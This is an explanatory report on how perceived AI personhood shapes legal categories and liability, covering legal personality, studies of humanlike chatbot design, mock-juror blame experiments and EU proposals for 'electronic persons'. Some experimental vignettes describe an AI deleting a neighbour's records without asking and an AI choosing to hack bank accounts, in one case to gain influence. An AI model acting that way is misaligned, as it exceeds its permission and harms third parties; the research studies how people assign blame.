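# How perceived AI personhood shapes regulatory categories and liability

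## Legal persons, products and humanlike machines

Perceived personhood is people's tendency to treat an artificial intelligence (AI) system as having a mind, feelings or a self, whether or not it does. Even simple technology can produce this tendency. In the 1960s, a program called Eliza posed as a therapist and rephrased whatever its users typed. Users often believed that the machine understood them, even after someone had explained the trick, as Chesterman (2026) recounts in *From Slaves to Synths*. Today's chatbots hold far better conversations, and companies often give them a name, a voice and a personality.

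The tendency to perceive AI systems as persons has begun to matter in law. Politicians have debated whether an AI system could become a legal person, and judges have had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Lawmakers in several American states and regulators in China have written rules for AI companions. These disputes raise the question of whether making an AI system humanlike changes the rules that its developer (the company that builds it) or operator (the company that offers it to users, often the same one) must follow. The answer depends on legal distinctions that everyday speech blurs, beginning with the meaning of "person".

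### Who counts as a person

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties, and can bring and defend lawsuits. Most legal systems recognise two kinds. A natural person is a human being, who has the status simply by being human. A juristic person (also called a "juridical", "fictional" or "moral" person) is a non-human entity, most often a company, to which a state has given certain rights and duties. For federal statutes in the United States, the U.S. Code (2022) defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise, and does not list machines.

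Juristic and natural persons differ in where their rights come from. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law creates juristic persons but merely recognises natural persons, who exist before any official act. A court can therefore dissolve a company, or look past it to the people behind it (piercing the corporate veil), but it may not dissolve a human being's basic rights in the same way.

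A company can be a legal person without having a mind because the powers that come with the status do not require one. Under a 1793 definition by the lawyer Stewart Kyd, which the Australian judge Patrick Keane (2022) quoted in a speech, a corporation can take and grant property, contract obligations, sue and be sued, and it continues as its members come and go. When a rule does depend on a state of mind, judges attribute a human being's to the company, as the House of Lords did in 1915 in *Lennard's Carrying Company Limited v Asiatic Petroleum Company Limited*. The company that owned the tanker *Edward Dawson* relied on a statute that protected shipowners against claims for losses that had happened without their "actual fault or privity". Viscount Haldane said that a corporation "is an abstraction. It has no mind of its own", so he looked for somebody whose acts counted as the company's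 own, which a mere employee's would not. According to the facts in Appeal Cases (1915), a second company managed the owner, and Haldane's search led to that second company's managing director, John M. Lennard.

Lawyers have never agreed on what a company is, and Chesterman sets out several theories. On one, the company is shorthand for a web of agreements among people. On another, it is purely the state's creation, an "artificial being, invisible, intangible", as the US Supreme Court put it in 1819. On a third, companies have interests and identities of their own, though this view has found more favour with sociologists than with judges. Courts decide cases without settling which theory is right. Chesterman also separates two reasons for giving anything legal personality. The instrumental reason is convenience, since it is easier to contract with one company than with ten thousand shareholders.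 The inherent reason is moral worth, which is why every human being qualifies.

New Zealand has given legal personality to a river without having to conclude that the river thinks, and temples in India have legal personality too. These cases can look like a precedent for machines. Chesterman counts the river and the temples as truly non-human persons. Alexander and colleagues disagree, and their reading seems more careful. They hold that the person in such a case is an organisation of human guardians with rights and duties concerning the river, while the water itself remains a thing.

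### AI systems as things

In law, anything that is not a legal person is a thing. Alexander and colleagues surveyed how the law treats AI systems and found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question classifies them as things. A thing cannot owe damages or hold a copyright. When a thing causes harm, courts look for a person to whom they can trace the harm, as they do when they hold an owner liable for a dog's bite.

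There are some apparent exceptions. American lawsuits such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) named goods as defendants so that a court could take charge of property whose owner was absent or unknown, not because the goods were accused of wrongdoing. In medieval Europe, people sometimes thought that an animal or object that had done harm contained an evil spirit, and the law treated it as a legal subject. Perceived personhood had a direct legal effect in those cases, but modern law has abandoned the practice.

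The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English private law applies to new technology, also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so only people and businesses can be liable for the harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Under American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), an AI system likewise cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case about an underage user's conversations with a chatbot character, the claims were against the chatbot's developer and Google, whose language model allegedly powered it, and not against the character, even though it may have seemed like a person to the user.

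This arrangement works less well when a system does something that nobody programmed or expected. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses separate legal personality for AI. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025) quotes the commission's concern about "liability gaps", cases in which no legal person is liable for what an AI system does. The commission added that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify that reform. Alexander and colleagues likewise think that courts can handle today's systems as things, using existing tools such as strict liability and compulsory insurance.

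### Humanlike design, and three questions about minds

Anthropomorphic design means building features into a system that make it seem human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) lists names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, and emotional and first-person language as examples. A companion app may also remember past conversations, send unprompted messages and claim to have missed the user. Freire and colleagues distinguish this design from anthropomorphism itself, in which an observer credits the machine with understanding or concern. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Shevlin that draws the same distinction, between "features of the system itself" and "user responses".

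Companies have commercial reasons to add such features. *AI Automatons* (2025) lists user engagement, comfort, trust and consumption among them, and notes that the effect can also backfire. But a system may also seem human unintentionally. Until recently only humans used language, and a model trained on human writing will sound like a human writer. In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) doubt that simple "do" and "do not" rules for designers can remove this impression. This complicates legislation, because a rule about names, voices or unprompted messages regulates design choices, while a rule based on how human a system seems to its users could catch developers who never intended that effect.

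People often conflate three questions about AI personhood: whether an AI system has a mind, whether people believe it does, and whether it has a legal status.

Whether an AI system has a mind is a question for science and philosophy, and no theory of consciousness is generally accepted. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Both surveys predate today's systems, so they are a weak guide to present opinion, but the later forecasts show that many researchers do not rule out AI with subjective experience in the coming decades.

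Public beliefs about AI consciousness are a question for psychology, and they can differ sharply from expert opinion. Freire and colleagues report that many users attribute some degree of consciousness to chatbots, and that those who are more familiar with chatbots and use them more often do so more readily.

Legislators and courts decide legal status, and their decision need not follow either of the other answers. A company has legal personality without having a mind, while a dog, which most people think has a mind, has no legal personality anywhere, even though legislators protect its welfare. Chesterman borrows the term "android fallacy" from the scholars Neil Richards and William Smart for the mistake of inferring moral agency from social behaviour. A similar mistake is to treat a statute that denies AI legal personality as proof that the machine has no mind.

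### What hangs on a regulatory category

Most of the practical consequences come from a system's regulatory category rather than from personhood. A regulatory category is a legal class such as product, service, medical device or companion chatbot (roughly, a chatbot that can sustain a relationship with its user). The feature or fact that brings a system into a category is the trigger. The developer or operator of a system in one category has duties that the developer of a similar system outside it may not have. For example, several US states require operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for detecting and addressing users' thoughts of suicide, or for preventing the chatbot from producing such content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The boundaries between categories are not always clear. The US Food and Drug Administration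 describes AI products as lying on a spectrum between those that are medical devices and those that are not, and acknowledges that this has confused users, particularly where nobody has promoted the product for medical use.

The category also determines who can enforce the duties. Every American state has a consumer protection statute against deceptive business practices. State attorneys general are the main enforcers, but many of these statutes also let injured consumers sue, which exposes companies to many more potential plaintiffs.

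The main divide in deciding who pays for an injury is between negligence and strict liability. Under the American negligence rule, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the victim must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury and closely enough connected to it, and that there was real damage. A company that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, even if its product hurt somebody. Under strict liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. *Product Liability*, a textbook chapter from VCU Libraries, uses a fall from a ladder to explain that some products put people at risk however carefully they are made, and that those who get hurt should have some way to seek compensation.

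Suppose a teenager comes to harm after months of talking with a chatbot that never checked the user's age. In a negligence case, the court would consider what the developer's staff knew or should have foreseen, and what a careful company would have done. Under strict liability, it would consider whether a design without an age check was defective. That is easier for the victim in one respect, but Alexander and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in a system whose workings remain opaque. Strict liability also applies only if the chatbot is a product, and American courts have differed on whether it is. In the European Union, strict liability covers AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for them, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

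Humanlike behaviour could matter even within negligence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This wider duty would depend on what the model does, whether or not its developer gave it a face and a name.

The victim's own conduct matters too. Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame in percentages and the court reduces the compensation by the victim's share, so the jury's view of who is to blame directly affects how much the victim collects. Someone with a loss of $100,000 and 20% of the fault collects $80,000. In some states a victim who bears half the fault collects nothing, as does a victim with any fault at all under the older rule of contributory negligence.

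### Four routes from perception to law

Perceiving an AI as a person can become a reason to grant or deny it legal status. People who see a machine as a person may want it to have rights or to be held responsible for its own acts. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, while Utah's legislature has since declared that AI is not a person. Alexander and colleagues expect pressure to grant legal status to grow if people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, since nobody can do either with a thing. Chesterman argues, in effect, that legal personality based on the human qualities people project onto AI would rest on an illusion.

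Humanlike features can also trigger special duties for a system's operator, as in the companion chatbot laws. Legislators who take this route do not have to decide whether the system is a person, because the duties depend on how it behaves and how people respond to it.

Plaintiffs may allege that a humanlike design is itself wrongful. Families have argued that developers designed AI characters in a way that made them especially unsafe for young users and failed to warn of the danger. A related claim is that a company deceived users by letting them think they were talking to a human being or a qualified professional. In these cases, perceived personhood helps explain how the harm happened, but the defendant is still a company.

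The remaining way perceived personhood could affect liability is through the judgments of jurors and the wider public. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving AI, and 36% of those who passed the checks gave some of it to the AI system. When told that an AI system cannot bear fault, these jurors often shifted part of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed the system. It is much less certain that seeing a mind in the machine causes any of this. The correlations between the fault that jurors gave the AI and how much mind they saw in AI systems were about 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. However, the questions about minds concerned the AI systems that jurors used in daily life, not the ones in the accidents, so the study could have missed an effect of a particular system's humanlike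 design.

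## How humanlike design affects whom people blame

A humanlike design can change who pays for an injury only if it makes people see something human in the system and that impression changes how they divide the blame. There is good evidence for the first step. The evidence for the second is more limited and mixed, and it comes almost entirely from people who read short hypothetical cases online.

### From design to perception

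To test the first step, researchers compare users' impressions of two versions of one chatbot. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which 1,101 adults each chatted with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers instructed the model to show humanlike behaviours often with about half of the participants and rarely with the rest. These behaviours included referring to its feelings and building a relationship with the user. On a standard questionnaire about humanlikeness, the first group rated their chatbot 4 out of 5 on average and the second group 3.25.

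Participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot, and a language model estimated whether a human or a non-human pronoun would fit it better. For the typical description of the restrained chatbot, a human pronoun was about three times as likely to fit as a non-human one, compared with four times for the other version. Instructing the chatbot to hold back therefore weakened the impression of a person but did not remove it.

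The same researchers ran simulated conversations with four leading models of 2024. The models behaved in humanlike ways most often when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, and one humanlike reply made another more likely. Anyone who judges a companion app by its first message will therefore miss much of the humanlike behaviour its users encounter.

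People can find a chatbot more humanlike without thinking it has more of a mind. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, gave 2,400 people in six countries one of four versions of a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One set of changes gave it a name such as Alex, a human emoji instead of a robot, a more informal tone and uneven reply times. The other set made it warmer and had it ask friendly follow-up questions. With both sets, users rated the chatbot 0.386 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, and each set alone added roughly 0.2. Their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. They sent it more messages than users of the plainest version sent, but did not entrust it with more in a game with real incentives.

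The results behind that average varied by country. The combined changes raised the humanlike rating significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, though, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

How much mind people see in a chatbot depends heavily on how researchers ask. In an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 75% rated a chatbot as conscious after about four minutes of small talk, although it was instructed not to pretend to be human. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it feel human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22.5% mentioned the speed of the replies.

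*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrasting survey result. It splits perceived mind, as psychologists commonly do, into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). The survey asked 975 Americans to rate a selection from 26 entities, and they rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity and did not talk to it, which may partly explain why the two surveys' results differ.

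Ladak and colleagues also found that people were more willing to hold machines responsible than to credit them with feelings. The researchers measured moral agency partly by asking whether an entity deserved to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A self-driving Tesla scored highest of the AIs, level with a chimpanzee. A Tesla has no human face and doesn't make small talk, so people can evidently blame a machine that lacks a humanlike manner.

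### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues (November 2026) studied what jurors do when they blame an AI system but the law does not let them assign it blame. Real verdicts cannot show this because an AI system never appears on the verdict form. The researchers therefore recruited 199 mock jurors through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and let them blame the AI system before telling them that they could not.

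Each participant first learned a simplified version of the negligence test. Participants then judged two of four invented cases, each about a loss of $100,000. All four cases featured an AI system called GenAIZ, the company that had developed and deployed it, a user, and a victim who was someone other than the user:

- A fan of an influencer made fake recordings of her crying that kidnappers had taken her, some with ordinary software and one with GenAIZ. A scammer used one of them, and nobody could tell which, to extort money from her husband.
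- A man with a kidney condition followed a GenAIZ diet plan that a friend had passed on, ignored its advice to see a doctor, and added a fast that the friend had suggested. The fast damaged his kidneys.
- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ. The company trained the system on it, other users extracted long passages, and the publisher cancelled the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asked GenAIZ to fix a slow website on a server that he shared with a neighbour. It deleted the neighbour's business records without asking.

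In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Of the 389 individual answers, 97 gave it some fault. The share varied widely by case. Nearly 40% of answers gave the AI some fault in the cases of the novel and the deleted records, where its output had clearly contributed to the harm. The figure was about 16% for the fake kidnapping and under 10% for the diet plan, which a doctor had testified was safe.

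Participants had different reasons for blaming the AI. One juror treated it almost as an independent wrongdoer. This juror put 65% of the fault for the deleted records on GenAIZ because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and declined to blame the company separately. Another saw the AI as an extension of its maker, giving it 35% of the fault but adding that it "can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

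In the second phase, the researchers told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the same 100% among the three remaining parties. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the leaked novel now went separate ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
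| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's share to the company. Juror B divided it among the company, the editor and the novelist in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C reduced the company's share and raised the novelist's to 25%. Under comparative fault, the novelist would recover $75,000 of his $100,000 loss with Juror C's allocation and $90,000 with Juror A's.

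Whether Juror B's answer counts as blame escaping from the company depends on the yardstick, and this explains why Nguyen and colleagues report two very different figures. If the company ought to absorb everything that jurors had put on its system, then blame moved to someone else in 71 of the 97 answers, or 73%. It went to the victim alone in 23 of them, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17. If proportional scaling is the fair baseline, blame moved in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (The researchers left out two answers that had put the entire fault on the AI, since there was nothing to scale up.)

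Both standards have some support in law. An employer is generally liable for all of an employee's fault, which supports the stricter count. But when a defendant cannot pay, American law usually divides the missing share among the others in proportion to their fault, which supports the lower count. The lower count is safer evidence that jurors shield companies, because jurors who merely scale up the remaining shares have not changed their minds about anyone. But that count is only 26 answers, about 7% of the valid answers in the study. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without hearing about the AI's legal status, so some of the change may come from people answering a hard question differently the second time.

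Nguyen and colleagues connect their finding to the "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account of automated systems, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. In the mock trials, the user often absorbed blame this way, and sometimes the victim did, despite usually not having operated anything.

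In the third phase, the researchers taught two-thirds of the participants a legal rule under which a small change in fault percentages has a large effect on payment, such as the rule that a victim with half the fault collects nothing. A live calculator showed the payment each answer would produce. Few people adjusted their verdicts in response. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the rule's threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who were not taught a rule. Those who crossed it did not mention money in their reasons. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, exactly enough to restore his compensation, and gave much the same explanation as before.

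At the end, participants rated the AI systems they used in daily life on agency and experience. The rank correlation between these ratings and the average fault participants had assigned to the AI was 0.12 for agency (95% confidence interval -0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (-0.04 to 0.26). Both intervals are entirely below 0.30, so the data are compatible with no link or a weak one, but not a moderate one.

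The measures were crude, however. Two-thirds of participants scored AI at zero on both questions about feelings, so there was little variation with which to detect a correlation. Answers to the two questions about agency correlated only moderately. GenAIZ also had the same name and no personality for every juror, so the experiment did not vary humanlikeness.

### Blame and the freedom to choose

In the mock trials, people took on the AI's share of the blame because the researchers had removed the AI. Other experiments suggest that an AI partner can shift blame towards people even when the AI could also be blamed. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a mistake made by a two-member team in a bank's loan department. The team was either two employees or an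 employee and an AI system. In most versions the mistake was serious, such as discriminating against applicants. The text did not indicate which member was at fault.

Participants then divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, and they gave the employee roughly 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. This happened even when they imagined themselves in the job. In the last experiment, those who imagined working with an AI accepted 55.6 points on average, compared with 45.3 for those who imagined a human colleague. This is surprising because people usually take less blame when they can pass it to someone else, and a disliked machine would seem easy to blame.

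Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free each teammate seems to act on its own judgement. Participants in the second experiment saw an AI teammate as less free than a human one, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI teammate raised the responsibility they assigned to the employee. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested perceived mind instead, asking participants whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. Participants rated the AI much lower than the human on these abilities, but the ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

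This evidence for the role of autonomy is suggestive but not decisive. Participants rated autonomy only after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. The researchers also did not vary how much freedom the AI had.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI system decided for itself. In their stories, a user and an AI together cause bank accounts to be hacked, and participants rated the blame of each on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money and it chose hacking on its own, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74. Participants thus blamed the AI more when it chose the means. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal, having decided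 that money would increase its influence, but this made no measurable difference (49 and 73).

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and the human hacked the accounts. The human received 87 points of blame, while the AI had received 47 for doing the same on a human's orders. The researchers suggest that participants blamed the AI less because they saw it as less able to refuse.

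In one further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or had released the system despite bad results. Participants gave the developer a strong causal role, and the user's ratings fell while the AI's stayed much the same. In another, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The user's blame then fell from 50 to 28 in the version where the AI chose the means. Participants rated each party separately, so adding a developer or describing the AI in more detail did not automatically lower the user's score.

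Older research on robots is less consistent. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) cites one experiment in which people blamed a robot about as much as the environment when they read that it was not autonomous, and almost as much as a human when they read that it was. It also cites a study in which people attributed more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency. People generally seem to blame robots more when they appear more autonomous, though the meanings of "autonomy" and "agency" vary somewhat between studies.

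If people blame an AI system because it seems free to choose, humanlike design could matter less than it seems, or only through certain features. A name and a friendly tone do not obviously suggest that a chatbot can choose. Unprompted messages might, since the system appears to have decided to get in touch, and so might claims to want something. None of these experiments tested such features, so this is a guess.

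### Varying humanlikeness and measuring blame together

Few researchers have changed how human an AI seems and then measured whom people blame. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) is the clearest attempt. In a preliminary study, 180 people read about moral failures modelled on real incidents, such as a photo service labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 7.8% to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer and 34.8% to the company. For each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI on a seven-point scale, participants gave it 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. The shares of the programmer and the government did not change significantly.

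This study was correlational, so it cannot show which came first, the perceived mind or the blame. Its results also fit poorly with the findings on autonomy, since the perceived capacity to feel was a stronger predictor of blame than the perceived capacity to plan. One possible reason is that Joo's AI systems acted without a human teammate, so participants were not comparing a constrained machine with a freer colleague.

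Joo then ran two experiments. In the first, 163 people read about an AI system that had favoured high-status people in distributing COVID-19 vaccines or had censored important news. Some participants read that the vaccine system was a program, while others read that it was "Tay", a tall man of 30 who liked coffee and hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Joo concludes that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it, and warns that companies could use their systems as scapegoats.

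The direction of the effect is plausible, and Ladak and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were more willing to punish robots that looked more human. But Joo's biography, which gave vaccine software a dog, humanizes a product much more than most companies would. Participants also only read about Tay, and they did so in early 2022, before ChatGPT had made conversation with a machine ordinary.

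Subtler cues may have little effect, at least when they come from journalists and not from the chatbot. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. About half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, and the rest got a version that did not. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while another read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by how responsible each was for harms in short scenarios.

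The human terms made no substantial difference to these rankings or to other opinions about AI, and the statistical analysis supported an absent or small effect. Another 97 people who read articles on the dangers of AI did change their views, so a single reading session can change opinions. The final sample of 815 was also larger than Joo's. However, Hou and colleagues tested the effect of reading about AI systems, which is a different experience from talking to a chatbot that tells a lonely user it missed them.

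Neither Joo nor Hou and colleagues had people talk to a humanlike chatbot and then judge a harm it had caused, and neither did the experiments on mock jurors, bank teams and hacked accounts. Most research groups have therefore either varied the chatbot's manner or asked about blame, but not both.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of "dark patterns" in chatbots (designs that steer users against their own interests), found that many participants who noticed such a design blamed the company's choices. But in a scenario where the model's reasoning was opaque, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. This evidence is indirect and the numbers are tiny, but together with the experiment in which Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer, it suggests that people tend to blame companies when they can see that somebody made a decision. A plaintiff may therefore do better with evidence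 that a company chose to build a chatbot that professes love than with only the chatbot's words.

### Mock jurors and real juries

Nguyen and colleagues' participants read one paragraph, answered alone at a computer and took about 48 minutes over the whole study, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence, listen to lawyers on both sides and argue with one another before they settle on a figure. The researchers accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey gave up voluntarily, which the researchers recommended to anyone who struggled with the screening questions. This procedure would have filtered out many people who serve on juries.

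The order of the questions was also artificial. Real jurors never assign a percentage of blame to an AI system and then reassign it, so nobody knows whether they do this silently or consider only the parties in front of them from the start. The experiment shows what people do with blame once they have placed it on a machine, but not how often jurors place it there.

Jurors' attitudes could push real verdicts for or against companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite Valerie Hans's finding that civil jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals but were also more suspicious of injured people. They also cite a survey by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

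In each of the four mock cases, the user and the victim were different people, so jurors who took blame off the company could shift some of it to a careless editor or friend. In *Garcia*, one of the lawsuits over companion chatbots, the user was also the victim. This difference could matter a great deal, because jurors who shifted fault to the user would be shifting it to the victim, and each percentage point of fault would reduce the compensation. They might be much less willing to do that to a child than to a man who ignored a warning about his kidneys. No experiment described here tested this.

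## Proposals to give AI legal personality

Because the law treats AI systems as things, a court that wants to compensate someone harmed by one must hold a person liable. Some lawyers and politicians have proposed making the system itself liable, or a company run by an AI agent (a program that pursues goals with little human supervision). The best-known proposal came from the European Parliament, whose members were thinking mainly about accidents.

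### Electronic persons in Europe

The European Parliament adopted the non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. In it, members asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on the legal questions that robots raise.

Members feared a gap in liability. Under the rules of the time, a victim could generally claim when a court could trace a robot's harmful act to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Robots that learn from experience would sometimes do things nobody had foreseen, and their victims might have nobody to claim against. Strict liability would not always help, because the victim still had to prove a defect. They saw a similar gap in contract law once machines chose their own trading partners and negotiated the terms.

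The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics mainly proposed compulsory insurance, similar to car insurance, for producers or owners of certain robots. A compensation fund would pay where no insurance existed, and manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund could have limited liability in return. In the last option listed, paragraph 59(f), Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

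In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality as one option, but did not propose granting it. The annex lists what members wanted in the directive, including insurance and a compensation fund but not electronic persons. Members also wrote that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

The proposed status did not depend on looking or sounding human either. The Parliament's criteria for a "smart robot" were autonomy, the ability to adapt its behaviour, some physical form and the absence of biological life. Learning was optional. A companion chatbot without a body would not have qualified, however human it seemed. Members worried that people, especially children and the elderly, would become emotionally attached to robots, but raised this separately from electronic personality.

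The liability gap is a weak argument for making robots legal persons. An electronic person can pay for damage only if someone gives it money. If the law can require a manufacturer to fund the robot, it can also require the manufacturer to pay the victim directly, whether or not anyone foresaw the accident. Strict liability and compulsory insurance both compensate victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

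In April 2018, more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personality for robots. They thought that science fiction and sensational press reports had led people to overestimate robots' abilities. The European Parliament's resolution opens with references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. The experts also argued that no existing legal model fitted. A robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity, while the legal status of a company requires people to represent and direct it.

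The Parliament then dropped the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance. The Commission has never proposed an electronic person, and the EU's new product liability rules make companies liable for harm caused by defective AI.

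### The company analogy and the empty purse

Advocates of legal personality for AI often compare AI systems to companies. They argue that legal systems give personality to mindless things when this simplifies trade or compensation, and that AI systems now do much of what made personality useful for companies, such as making contracts and causing losses. Chesterman agrees that most states could create AI persons, and expects that other states would probably recognise them. But he argues that no state has to do this and that, at present, none should.

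Chesterman's main objection is that a company is a group of people, so its decisions can be traced to them, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but the car's liability would be meaningless if it owned nothing. Chesterman draws on a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who warned that synthetic persons could shield the people behind them. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), by Pasquale, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, similarly argues that robot rights resemble corporate rights more than human rights and could protect today's AI industry from accountability.

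The claim that legal personality would make contracting more convenient is also doubtful. Programs already make binding contracts under laws such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which does not treat them as persons. Chesterman explains that the law regards the program as an extension of its user, so its contracts bind the user, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

Some scholars look to ancient Rome for a compromise. Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have compared AI systems to Roman slaves who traded with a fund called a *peculium*. These slaves were not legal persons, and their masters were generally liable for such dealings only up to the value of the fund. A similar arrangement for AI would limit what creditors can collect, much as legal personality would, without making the machine a person.

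Such a limit affects behaviour before any accident happens. Suppose a delivery business run by an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year, and a $60,000 precaution would remove the risk. The average harm is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so the precaution is worth its price. A company liable for the full $10 million would buy it.

Now suppose the business belongs to an AI entity that holds $1 million, and nobody else is liable for its debts. The entity can lose at most $1 million, so it stands to lose only $10,000 on average, and it will skip the precaution to save $50,000. If the accident happens, the victims collect $1 million and bear the other $9 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the entity held at least $6 million.

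Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it affects small companies run by people too. Compulsory insurance, the Parliament's main remedy in 2017, can solve it, but only if the insurer can check which entities have taken the precaution. An insurer that had to cover the whole $10 million would then charge about $100,000 to an entity that skipped the precaution and much less to one that took it.

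### Many companies, one model

Lawmakers could require every AI entity to hold a minimum amount of capital. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this would not be enough, partly because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026).

Suppose the delivery business has ten vehicles, each with a 0.1% chance of causing the $10 million accident, and a $60,000 software fix would make all ten safe. If one company holding $10 million owns the whole fleet, its expected loss is $100,000, so it buys the fix. If the owner instead splits the fleet and capital equally among ten companies, the victims of any one accident can recover at most $1 million. The companies' combined expected loss falls to $10,000, and the fix is no longer worth buying. In Zucca's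 analysis, owners keep most of this advantage even when each entity holds several units of the business.

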